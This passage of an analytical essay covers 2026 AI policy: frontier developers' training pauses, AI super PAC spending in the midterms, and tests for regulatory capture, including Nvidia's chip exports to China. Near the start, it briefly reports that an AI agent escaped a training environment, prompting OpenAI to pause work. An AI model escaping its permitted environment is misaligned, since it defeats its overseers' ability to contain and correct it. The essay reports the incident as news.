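OpenAI had meanwhile stopped some of its own work unilaterally. On August 18 it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, on models it meant to deploy. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reports that its largest planned training run also remained on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on August 28. In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped a training environment. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) cites a Wall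 Street Journal report that OpenAI also abandoned the release of the successor to its leading model, GPT-6 Astra, because the new model had done worse in safety tests.

These pauses aren't good evidence that OpenAI had begun to expect restraint from its rivals. Accidents had lowered OpenAI's payoff from building, which can change a firm's choice even if its forecast stays the same. Suppose the risk of an accident takes 2 points from any player that builds. The threshold in the game rises from 1/9 to 1/3, so a firm would hold even if it saw a 30 percent chance that its rival would build. If the firm fixed its security and removed the risk, the threshold would fall back to 1/9, which would explain why OpenAI's pauses were temporary.

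### Developments in November

In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" but repeated that the industry should slow down. He announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He called the delay substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. On those figures, six weeks is between 12 and 23 percent of the lead over China.

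Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successors. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Amodei recommended a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found Anthropic's offer wholly inadequate. On his optimistic assumption that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of runaway self-improvement from dangerous capabilities, the 14-day waits would add 84 days in all.

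Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a personal blog post, makes the most important objection in the game, which is that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see when training begins. The company had already told investors in its October filing for a stock market listing that it was delaying a training run by more than a month. Lying in such a filing carries legal risk, so the schedule probably did change. But a rival deciding whether to hold would want to check Anthropic's schedule for itself. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights Amodei's concession in September that in Anthropic's own reports "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

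Other critics disagreed with Amodei about what a pause by one side would achieve. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, then negotiate, and resume only if the talks fail. Such a pause could make China think America is less likely to build, provided China can see that the pause is real. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. His answer would show whether he opposes a pause because he expects others to defect or because he wants development to continue anyway.

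OpenAI moved toward a shared limit in the same month. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to pass a common level of capability until they can monitor their models better. He suggested perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as one measure. But each laboratory uses different data, and later training can make a model more capable without changing the score. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then backed shared limits so that cautious developers would not fall behind. They did not name a first limit, an inspector or a penalty (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Without those, an agreement would do little to reassure a developer that distrusts its rivals.

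### Statements, schedules and spending

The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic greatly changed what they said about slowing down during 2026, and the companies' training schedules slipped by weeks. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical employees to safety work and planned to move more than 100 others, but smaller-scale research continued, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

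The top of the range for planned 2026 capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft fell by only $5 billion, or less than 1 percent, between July and October, according to Fitzgerald. Microsoft had not changed its plans but lowered its figure because suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Alphabet expects to spend more than $300 billion in 2027, up from just over $200 billion in 2026, according to the Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*.

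This test is imperfect because the four companies order equipment far ahead and can use most of it to serve existing models. The developers that paused are also mostly customers of these companies. A better test would compare the share of computing power that OpenAI and Anthropic devote to training new frontier models before and after September.

### Are the forecasts simply right?

Perhaps people expect AI to grow because it is useful, and their expectation does little to cause the growth. Miller (2026), in *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*, reported that both companies' cloud businesses grew strongly. Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, rose 48 percent in a year, while the company's capital spending rose about 30 percent. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* describes a survey of 180 senior technology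 executives at large American companies, none of whom planned to cut their AI budgets.

Customers' planned budgets are not fully independent evidence that AI is useful, because many of the surveyed companies expect to wait years for a payoff and so are relying on forecasts too. Some may be buying AI because they think competitors are. Renewals by customers who have already measured a gain would be better evidence.

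Investors and customers now disagree, which could help separate the two explanations. In a Bank of America survey in November, 52 percent of fund managers expected at least one big cloud company to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. If the companies cut back while paying customers still want more capacity, their spending must have depended heavily on investors' beliefs. If they keep spending despite investors' doubts, the reason could be either customer demand or fear of rivals.

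To tell whether a company is responding to its rivals or to demand, researchers would need to find cases in which it learned something new about a rival's plans but nothing new about its own customers. A company that responds only to demand would leave its orders unchanged. Verified restraint by rivals would be an even better test. If a developer trained a larger model despite good evidence that its rivals were holding back, it could not blame them for its decision.

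Until someone collects such evidence, adaptive expectations are a moderately well-supported explanation of why firms will not stop unilaterally, but a weaker explanation of why AI spending is growing at all. AI's usefulness better explains why people keep using existing models than why governments would fail to cap the training of new ones.

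## Concentrated interests and AI money in elections

A government might fail to cap AI training because the few firms that would lose from a cap fight harder than the many people who would gain. The American economist Mancur Olson explained this imbalance in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Since people can benefit from a law without working for it, a member of a group will act alone only if its share of the gain exceeds the whole cost of acting.

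### Olson's condition in numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a proposed law would cost an AI firm $10 billion and that a $50 million campaign would cut the law's chance of passing by one percentage point. The campaign would save the firm $100 million on average, so the firm will pay for it even if nobody else contributes.

Now suppose the same law would benefit 200 million voters by $100 each, or $20 billion in all. A $50 million campaign that raised the law's chance of passing by one percentage point would be worth $200 million to voters together but only $1 to each. If every voter paid 25 cents, all would come out ahead. But if influence is proportional to money, one voter's 25 cents would return about half a millionth of a cent to that voter.

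The same problem can arise inside an industry. If ten firms each stood to lose $1 billion, the campaign would be worth $10 million to each, and none would pay for it alone. They could share the cost. Olson thought small groups manage this more easily than large ones because members notice when someone doesn't pay. Large groups usually have to offer a private reward for joining, as the AARP did with insurance.

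Political spending can be worthwhile for a firm even if it has little effect. If a law would cost a firm $10 billion, the firm breaks even on $54 million spent opposing it by lowering the law's chance of passing by 0.54 percentage points, an effect too small to detect in election results. Heavy spending therefore suggests that donors have a lot at stake, but it doesn't show that the spending works.

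### Resistance and attention

The economist Gary Becker argued in a 1983 article that groups harmed by a policy push back against it. A policy that favors one group usually costs everyone else more than the group gains, and this net loss tends to grow faster than the favor. Suppose an exemption worth $10 billion to AI firms costs others $12 billion, and one worth $20 billion costs them $28 billion. The second $10 billion of gain adds $16 billion of harm, so opponents have more reason to resist each further favor. But they must notice the harm and be able to organize against it, so the risk of a future accident creates little pressure.

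In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper compared fights over corporate takeover rules in Europe and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted when voters ignored the subject, because politicians relied on business for expertise and had no votes to gain by opposing it. Managers did worse on high-salience issues, those that voters noticed and cared about, such as executive pay.

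A large campaign may attract attention. Suppose the firm's $50 million campaign lowers the law's chance of passing by one percentage point if voters don't notice who is behind it, but raises it by one point if they do. If the firm has a 60 percent chance of escaping notice, the expected reduction is only 0.2 points, worth $20 million to the firm. The campaign pays only if the chance of escaping notice is above 75 percent.

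### Who paid, and how much

Two networks of super PACs fought over AI regulation in the November 2026 midterm elections for Congress. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Public First supports stronger safeguards.

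*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave Leading the Future $25 million each. Greg Brockman of OpenAI had given the same amount, according to NDTV Profit. The network announced $140 million in commitments, but by October it had raised a little over $75 million, according to figures that Newmoney.gr attributes to the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group. If that is right, these three donors supplied nearly all the money raised. Olson expected small groups like this to act, although the companies with the largest AI investments mostly did not fund this network. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft have their own committees for campaign donations, and Meta announced $65 million for state contests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to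 elect AI-friendly candidates*.

Public First depends heavily on Anthropic. Its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, Scripps News reports. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending Anthropic's money on elections. The condition may matter less than it appears to, because a gift that covers other work lets the group spend more of its remaining money on campaigns. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own.

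The table adds Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which Leading the Future took as its model.

| | Leading the Future | Public First | Fairshake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national AI rules | Stronger AI safeguards | Favorable crypto rules |
| Main known funders | Andreessen, Horowitz, Brockman | Anthropic (nonprofit arm), Amodei | Coinbase, Ripple, Andreessen Horowitz |
| Reported spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million, by its own count | $166 million |
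| Winners among those it backed | 41 of 48, two races undecided | 10 of 17 | 86 of 93 races, by its own count |

These totals cover more than the spending on House and Senate races reported in federal filings. White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026) puts spending on those races by all AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 seats, of which $50.2 million helped Democrats. By comparison, The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that one Republican super PAC spent more than $558 million, and that the candidates it supported in its top five races all lost.

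### Why win rates prove little

Leading the Future will have backed between 41 and 43 winners among its 48 candidates, depending on two races that were undecided in the early count, including the Senate race in Mississippi. A network with no influence could have done as well. If it backed 40 candidates who each had a 95 percent chance of winning anyway and eight who each had a 40 percent chance, about 41 would win on average.

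Counting wins exaggerates the success of crypto and AI super PACs. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. About half of its money went to candidates who lost. For crypto and AI super PACs combined, safe bets made up 61 percent of races but received only 18 percent of the money.

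Public First backed fewer candidates and took on some difficult races, so its lower win rate doesn't show that it was less effective. One of its winning candidates, Colorado Democrat Manny Rutinel, unseated a Republican incumbent.

Money can still matter in a safe seat if the party's nomination is open, because the primary practically decides who goes to Congress. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reports that Leading the Future pledged $1.5 million to three Republicans who faced primary challengers in reliably Republican districts. But Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC* names two front-runners who also received money, Julia Letlow in Louisiana and Kevin Hern in Oklahoma, both endorsed by Donald Trump. A fair test of the money's effect would compare candidates who received it with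 candidates who did not but had similar polling before it arrived.

Losses are hard to interpret too. White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) reports that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races decided. If each race were an independent coin toss, the chance of three or fewer wins would be about 7 percent. But the races were not independent, because a strong national swing to the Democrats affected all of them, and the money had backed Republicans in most.

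Candidates who win with the industry's support may still take positions their backers oppose. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails. A better measure of the network's influence would be how the legislators it backed vote on bills its funders oppose, compared with similar legislators it did not back.

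### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. When he ran for Congress in Manhattan, Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

Early ads against Bores attacked his former job at Palantir, a data analysis company that works for the federal immigration agency. Bores said the ads were false and that he had left because of the company's work for the agency. Leading the Future also kept AI out of ads for candidates it liked. One ad praised Chris Gober, a Republican, as a "MAGA warrior" and did not explicitly mention AI (Texas Tribune, 2026). This strategy fits Culpepper's finding, which suggests that a group with an unpopular cause will try to win on other subjects.

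But the scale of the fight drew attention to AI money itself. Bores said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). That is a losing candidate's judgment, and AI's salience was rising for other reasons. In June, a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people found that AI had risen faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th of 39 in importance, Fortune (2026) reported. Exit polls suggest that it mattered much more by November.

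The result is weak evidence that Leading the Future can defeat its critics. The group spent about half as much as the other side, and a critic quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) took its failure to celebrate as a sign that it did not think it had caused the loss. It also gained no obvious ally in Congress. Its best hope of a return on its spending was that other legislators would see what happened to Bores and decide to leave AI alone.

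Deterrence is hard to measure because there is no record of the bills legislators were afraid to introduce. At least some legislators were not deterred. Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had defied White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, won his race for the Utah state Senate. Rutinel and California's Scott Wiener, the architects of two of the most sweeping state AI laws, won seats in Congress with Public First's help. But all three had taken up AI regulation before Bores lost, so a better test would be whether legislators with no record on AI became less likely to sponsor such bills after June.

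The campaign against Bores also cost Leading the Future money. After heavy criticism from OpenAI employees, Brockman backed out of a planned second donation of $25 million, which would have increased the network's total by about a third. Ron Conway, its only named Democratic funder, distanced himself from the group in October and said he would not donate again. This is self-undermining feedback, because the group's attempt to use political power left it with less money for later attempts. OpenAI's employees had leverage over Brockman that ordinary voters lack, because his company depends on their work.

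### A safe Senate seat that was lost

After the primaries, both networks largely withdrew from competitive races. Sledge found that by late October only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. In September, Leading the Future had announced support for eight general-election candidates, all in races that the Cook Political Report rated uncompetitive. The four Senate races were in Louisiana, Mississippi, South Carolina and South Dakota, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*.

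Trump had won South Carolina by 18 points in 2024, but by October Republican Senator Darline Graham was at risk of losing her seat. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Building the Future, a new super PAC closely linked to Leading the Future, put $4.8 million into the race in the final weeks. White counts about $4.1 million in AI money for Graham. She lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline."

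AI money arrived because Graham was already losing ground, just as money goes to other candidates because they are certain to win, so her defeat doesn't show that the money hurt her. Republicans also lost Senate races in Texas, Iowa and Kansas, so the national swing may explain most of her defeat. Several million dollars could not reverse that swing, even in a state that had recently been safe.

### The crypto model

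AI donors expected more because Fairshake had succeeded in 2024. It spent $40 million to help defeat Sherrod Brown, a crypto-skeptical senator from Ohio, and backed winners in 52 of the 61 races in which it spent at least $100,000. Lawmakers whom the crypto industry had helped elect then joined in passing a law to promote stablecoins, digital tokens tied to the dollar. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants tougher AI rules, said members of both parties were scared that AI donors would do the same.

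In 2026 Brown ran for Ohio's other Senate seat and won, although the crypto industry spent $64 million to stop him, about 60 percent more than before. His opponent and the national mood were different this time, but if money had decided the first race, the larger sum should have had a better chance of defeating him. CNA's *Crypto's midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* recounts that the Senate had voted two months earlier against advancing the Clarity Act, the industry's next major bill. Callander had used crypto to show how fast an industry can gain political influence. The industry's record since then shows that one good election can produce a law but doesn't guarantee that the next bill will pass.

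Critics of Leading the Future argue that AI is harder to defend than crypto because people encounter it every day and worry about their jobs and electricity bills. That is plausible, but it probably isn't the whole explanation, because Fairshake also lost races, including its most expensive one, even though most people rarely encounter crypto. The swing against Republicans hurt both industries, and one election isn't enough to separate the effect of that swing from the effect of public anger at AI.

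### An industry on both sides

Unlike crypto donors, AI donors faced a large rival inside their own industry, partly because they had copied crypto's methods. Brad Carson, who helped launch Public First, called Leading the Future "the forcing function" for his group. A third network, Guardrails Alliance, started in June with the explicit aim of countering industry money. It spent $612,000 against Laurie Buckhout, a North Carolina Republican whom Leading the Future had supported in her primary. She lost. These groups organized against a spending campaign before it had produced a policy, whereas the losers in Becker's account were resisting a policy's cost.

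The split is consistent with Olson, whose condition applies to anyone with enough at stake, on either side. Suppose a strict safety rule would cost Anthropic $1 billion in compliance but bring it $2 billion in business from rivals that find the rule harder to meet. A $40 million gift would then pay for itself if it raised the rule's chance of passing by more than four percentage points. Nothing in the public record shows that Anthropic made such a calculation. WYSU (2026) reports that the company said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while vast resources went to opponents of regulation. Its donations are compatible with either that motive or the commercial one.

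An AI company paying for a campaign on behalf of a scattered public is a larger departure from Olson's theory. In that theory, voters cannot organize because each has too little at stake, but a rich ally can organize for them, whatever its reasons. The public then depends on that ally, which may stop paying if a proposed limit threatens its own business.

Some of Public First Action's money is even harder to explain by self-interest. Carson said the group had received donations from employees of OpenAI and Google, according to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. No individual employee could expect a donation to change the law enough to repay its cost. Olson accepted that his theory did not explain groups that people support out of conviction, and some of the people who build AI appear to support AI safety for that reason.

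The two networks also disagree about less than their spending suggests. Both support some guardrails, including protections for children online, and their main dispute is over whether federal law should override state AI laws. Because companies and their employees fund both sides, the industry is a weak obstacle to audits and disclosure. The split is much weaker evidence of how the industry would respond to a cap on training, because Amodei opposes a pause and a proposal that threatened every developer's next model could unite the two networks.

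### Blocking a law, and lobbying over its details

Leading the Future can also succeed by preventing legislation. Its spokesman, Jesse Hunt, said after the election that "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". If a bill has independent chances of 60 percent in the House, 40 percent in the Senate and 50 percent of getting the president's signature, its overall chance is 12 percent. Opponents who secure 41 senators reduce that to zero, while supporters who secure 60 raise it only to 30 percent. However, the national rulebook the network wants must pass the same veto points, and states can keep regulating while Congress does nothing.

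Lobbying attracts less attention than elections. According to reports filed with Congress, OpenAI spent $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024, though its total covers much besides AI. These figures predate both AI super PAC networks, so they are only a baseline. Brockman's one completed donation was about 14 times OpenAI's federal lobbying spending in 2024.

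Companies with small lobbying budgets can still be influential. Culpepper argues that companies are most likely to get their way on technical matters that few voters follow, where a lobbyist's main asset is expertise. An AI company that backs losing candidates in an election over data centers might still persuade an agency to adopt its definition of a frontier model or to limit what an outside auditor may inspect.

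## Regulatory capture and how to test for it in AI

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry consistently steers regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. If an agency adopts an AI company's definition of a frontier model, the company may have captured the agency, or it may simply have offered the best definition. Some critics of AI policy use "regulatory capture" to mean rules that are too weak because companies shaped them, while others use it to mean rules that are too strict because leading companies want to keep out smaller rivals.

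### Stigler's trade

The American economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in a 1971 article. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, quotes its thesis that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". A government can do things for an industry that the industry can't do for itself, such as paying subsidies, fixing prices or keeping out newcomers. In return, the industry can supply the votes and money that politicians need. Voters pay for this bargain but rarely organize against it, for the reason Olson gave.

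The model also predicts that established firms will prefer rules that keep out competitors over subsidies. Suppose ten firms share a subsidy of $100 million, or $10 million each. If the subsidy attracts ten more firms, each share falls to $5 million. A licensing rule that keeps newcomers out and lets the ten firms collect an extra $100 million in total from customers would leave each with $10 million. This is why some people are suspicious when a leading AI company asks for licensing.

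### Jobs and a shared outlook

An industry can also influence officials through the revolving door, the movement of staff between government and companies, without giving them votes or donations. An official who hopes to work for an AI company has a reason not to anger it, and a company that hires a former official gains their contacts. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, describe the case of Cédric O, a former senior French official who co-founded the AI startup Mistral and then lobbied for an exemption for it in the European Union's AI Act. His case shows what a company gains by recruiting a former official, but it doesn't show that he favored the industry while in office, since he had been known as a critic of it.

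The prospect of an industry job could even make officials stricter. One expert interviewed by Wei and colleagues expected companies to compete to hire whoever writes the first AI rules. The more complicated those rules are, the more a company would pay for someone who understands them.

Cultural capture is harder to detect. Officials may come to share an industry's assumptions because they admire its leaders, move in the same circles or see themselves as the same kind of people, and then favor the industry sincerely. Leach's study of Senate hearings found senators calling AI inevitable. It drew on the political theorist Steven Lukes, who argued that power can work by shaping what people believe their interests to be. But a senator could also come to believe AI is inevitable by reading the news, so the belief alone does not show capture.

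### The Carpenter–Moss test

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) argues that people diagnose capture far too easily. One example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision and would lean further toward the railroads as it aged. Writers have often cited the letter as evidence that the railroads captured the commission, but it shows only that one observer with a stake in the outcome predicted they would.

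Carpenter and Moss set a higher standard. In their definition, which New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes in full, the industry must intend to turn regulation toward its own interests, act on that intention and succeed "consistently or repeatedly". Anyone who alleges capture therefore has to show three things:

1. What the public interest is in that area of policy.
2. That policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted.
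3. That the industry acted to cause the move, which would not have happened otherwise.

People disagree about what the public interest is, so Carpenter suggested in ProMarket that investigators look for it in laws that Congress passed, the president signed and the courts upheld if challenged.

The industry liking a policy isn't enough to show capture. Carpenter and Moss's *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2014), a chapter of the same book, lists innocent explanations. The agency may be representing a legitimate interest or giving sensible weight to a firm's circumstances, or the public and the industry may want the same thing.

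An agency's agreement with the industry it regulates can be weak evidence of capture, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an observer sees a 30 percent chance that an industry has captured an agency. A captured agency would side with the industry in 90 percent of its decisions, and an independent one in 60 percent. One decision in the industry's favor should then raise the observer's estimate to only 39 percent. If the observer instead learned that the agency had overruled its own staff after a private meeting with the industry, the estimate should rise to 77 percent, assuming captured agencies do this in 40 percent of cases and independent ones in 5 percent.

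### What researchers have found in AI policy

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with American researchers, advocates and current or former congressional staff. Four interviewees were experts from the European Union or Britain. The interviewers did not approach anyone working at the time for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed the experts a list of ways companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

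| Channel | How it works | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Companies steer debate toward certain problems and solutions | 15 |
| Advocacy | Companies lobby, meet officials privately and host events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Companies fund university researchers or lend them computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Companies withhold or select facts about their models | 9 |
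| Status | Officials defer to engineers and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Companies influence news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Companies give campaign money or favors such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Information overload | Companies submit more material than officials can assess | 1 |
| Procedural obstruction | Companies delay the work of standards bodies | 1 |

These figures count opinions about which channels were important and don't measure how far any channel changed policy. Most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy, though many worried about the industry's influence. The low figure for donations also predates the AI super PACs.

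Two studies from 2026 looked at documents instead. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, lists 27 mechanisms of capture and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. Attempts to shape public debate were among the most common, as were violations and contentious readings of existing law. Birhane and colleagues want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but they state that their study doesn't measure how much capture occurs. A company's claim to reporters that regulation stifles innovation can count as an instance even if it doesn't influence any official.

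*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) exam 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals or requests for information about AI to test whether businesses gain control over regulators by supplying more technical evidence than anyone else. For comments of the same length, businesses offered less evidence overall, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. The paper finds little support for the idea that comments *alone* give industry such control.

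That result counts against one theory of capture, but it is not evidence against private lobbying. A laboratory's most valuable information concerns its own models, which it can describe without citing anything. Even comments that agencies acknowledge often change little. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

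### Nvidia's chip sales to China

Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, is a more concrete case. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Trump agreed to let the company sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 percent of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing license applications for these sales case by case instead of presuming it would deny them, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026).

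In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Congress stated a public interest. The law directs the government to restrict exports that would significantly strengthen another country's military to the detriment of American security, after considering the effect on the American economy. On the day Trump announced the H200 decision, the Justice Department revealed a smuggling case involving H100 and H200 chips. Savov's *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips* reports that the federal prosecutor called the chips "integral to modern military applications".

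Officials also had a security argument for selling the chips. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes their view that limited sales could slow China's effort to build its own chips, while newer Nvidia designs remained off-limits. If they were right, the decision might have served both the law's purpose and Nvidia's interests.

Policy moved toward what Nvidia wanted, but only part of the way. Licensing records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released in November 2026 show that by May 11 Commerce had approved 879,868 chips from Nvidia and its rival AMD, about 26 percent of the 3.4 million the companies had asked for. Alibaba got permission to buy 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it had sought, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*.

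Tencent, whose 150,000 chips made up 17 percent of the approved total, had been on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies since January 2025. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Alibaba, Baidu and BYD joined the list in June, after the approvals. (The Pentagon had briefly named them in February but withdrew that list.) Critics noted that over 30 percent of the approved chips were for listed companies, but that figure includes the later additions and so overstates what Commerce ignored.

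Chinese companies bought few of the chips at first. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* says buyers held back after guidance from the Chinese government. Nvidia booked $2.4 billion in H200 sales to China in the three months to October, about 2.2 percent of its data center revenue, and then stopped shipping.

It is unclear whether Nvidia caused the change. Huang had access to the president and got much of what he asked for. Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) also reports that in January Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, spoke to more than a dozen officials who were writing the export terms. He reportedly told them that he had met with Trump and Huang, and that "He wants this to go fast". If the report is accurate, Nvidia's lawyer was relaying the president's wishes to officials who were deciding how to regulate Nvidia. This is stronger evidence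 than the lobbying, because Nvidia was pressing officials while they wrote the rules. But the meeting concerned the terms of the sales. Trump had already approved the sales themselves, possibly for the revenue or the security argument.

The definition also requires a pattern. The government had cleared a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, about six months before the H200, so at least two decisions favored Nvidia. But the government kept the company's best chips out of China, and in November 2026 Commerce restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips through overseas data centers. Carpenter treats capture as a spectrum from weak to strong. If Nvidia captured export policy, the capture was weak, because the company loosened the controls without making them worthless.

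### The Megaspeed inquiry

Nvidia's critics also accuse it of interfering with enforcement. According to Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, committed to buying $2 billion worth of Nvidia chips in 2024. The New York Times later reported that Megaspeed had made restricted chips available to Chinese companies. The table separates the public record, including the government's account in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, from allegations that no court or agency has confirmed.

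| Subject | On the record | Alleged | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| The investigation | Commerce opened it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025; the Justice Department later took the lead | Nvidia's lawyers contacted Commerce's agents, who then lost the case to the Justice Department | Commerce says it followed proper procedure |
| Nvidia's sales | Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025 | A Malaysian subsidiary received large shipments for eight more months | Nvidia says Commerce gave permission |
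| Diversion to China | Commerce put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist in November 2026, citing a risk of diversion | Megaspeed helped Chinese companies obtain restricted chips | Megaspeed denies wrongdoing |

Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026) notes that the departments announced no charges against the company. Transferring a case to the Justice Department might delay it, but could also escalate it, because only prosecutors can bring criminal charges. To show capture, investigators would have to find out what Nvidia's lawyers asked for and what the agents had planned before the lawyers called.

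*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House Democrats are also examining whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family influenced his decisions. If they did, that would be a conflict of interest, but it would count as capture only if Nvidia had acted to bring about that influence.

The inquiry became a national scandal when the Times reported that American intelligence officials considered Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, to be a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. Attorney General Todd Blanche said investigators had not concluded whether she was a spy. Jensen Huang resigned on November 12, but Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied the directors.

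Whatever influence Nvidia had over the White House, it had not captured Congress. The Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding chip restrictions to the annual defense bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. By December 1 none of this was law, and Nvidia was looking for Democratic lobbyists. Still, the reaction fits Culpepper's finding that business does worse once voters notice an issue.

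### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court.

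Critics could call this capture, since the companies made voluntary promises where a government might have imposed a law. In 2024, some of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed already worried that voluntary commitments would set the agenda for later regulation. But the public interest is hard to define here, because Congress has passed no general law on what frontier AI rules should achieve. The same experts gave 14 different answers when asked about the proper goals of AI regulation.

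It is also unclear whether policy moved toward the industry. A promise to accept outside auditors is a small step toward oversight if the alternative was no rule, and Trump opposed strict rules anyway. The accord would be a move away from oversight only if a binding law would otherwise have passed.

There is also no good evidence that the companies sought a voluntary deal to avoid a law. Reuters reported that OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules earlier that month. That doesn't prove OpenAI wanted such rules, since Wei and colleagues found that many companies support regulation less in private than in public.

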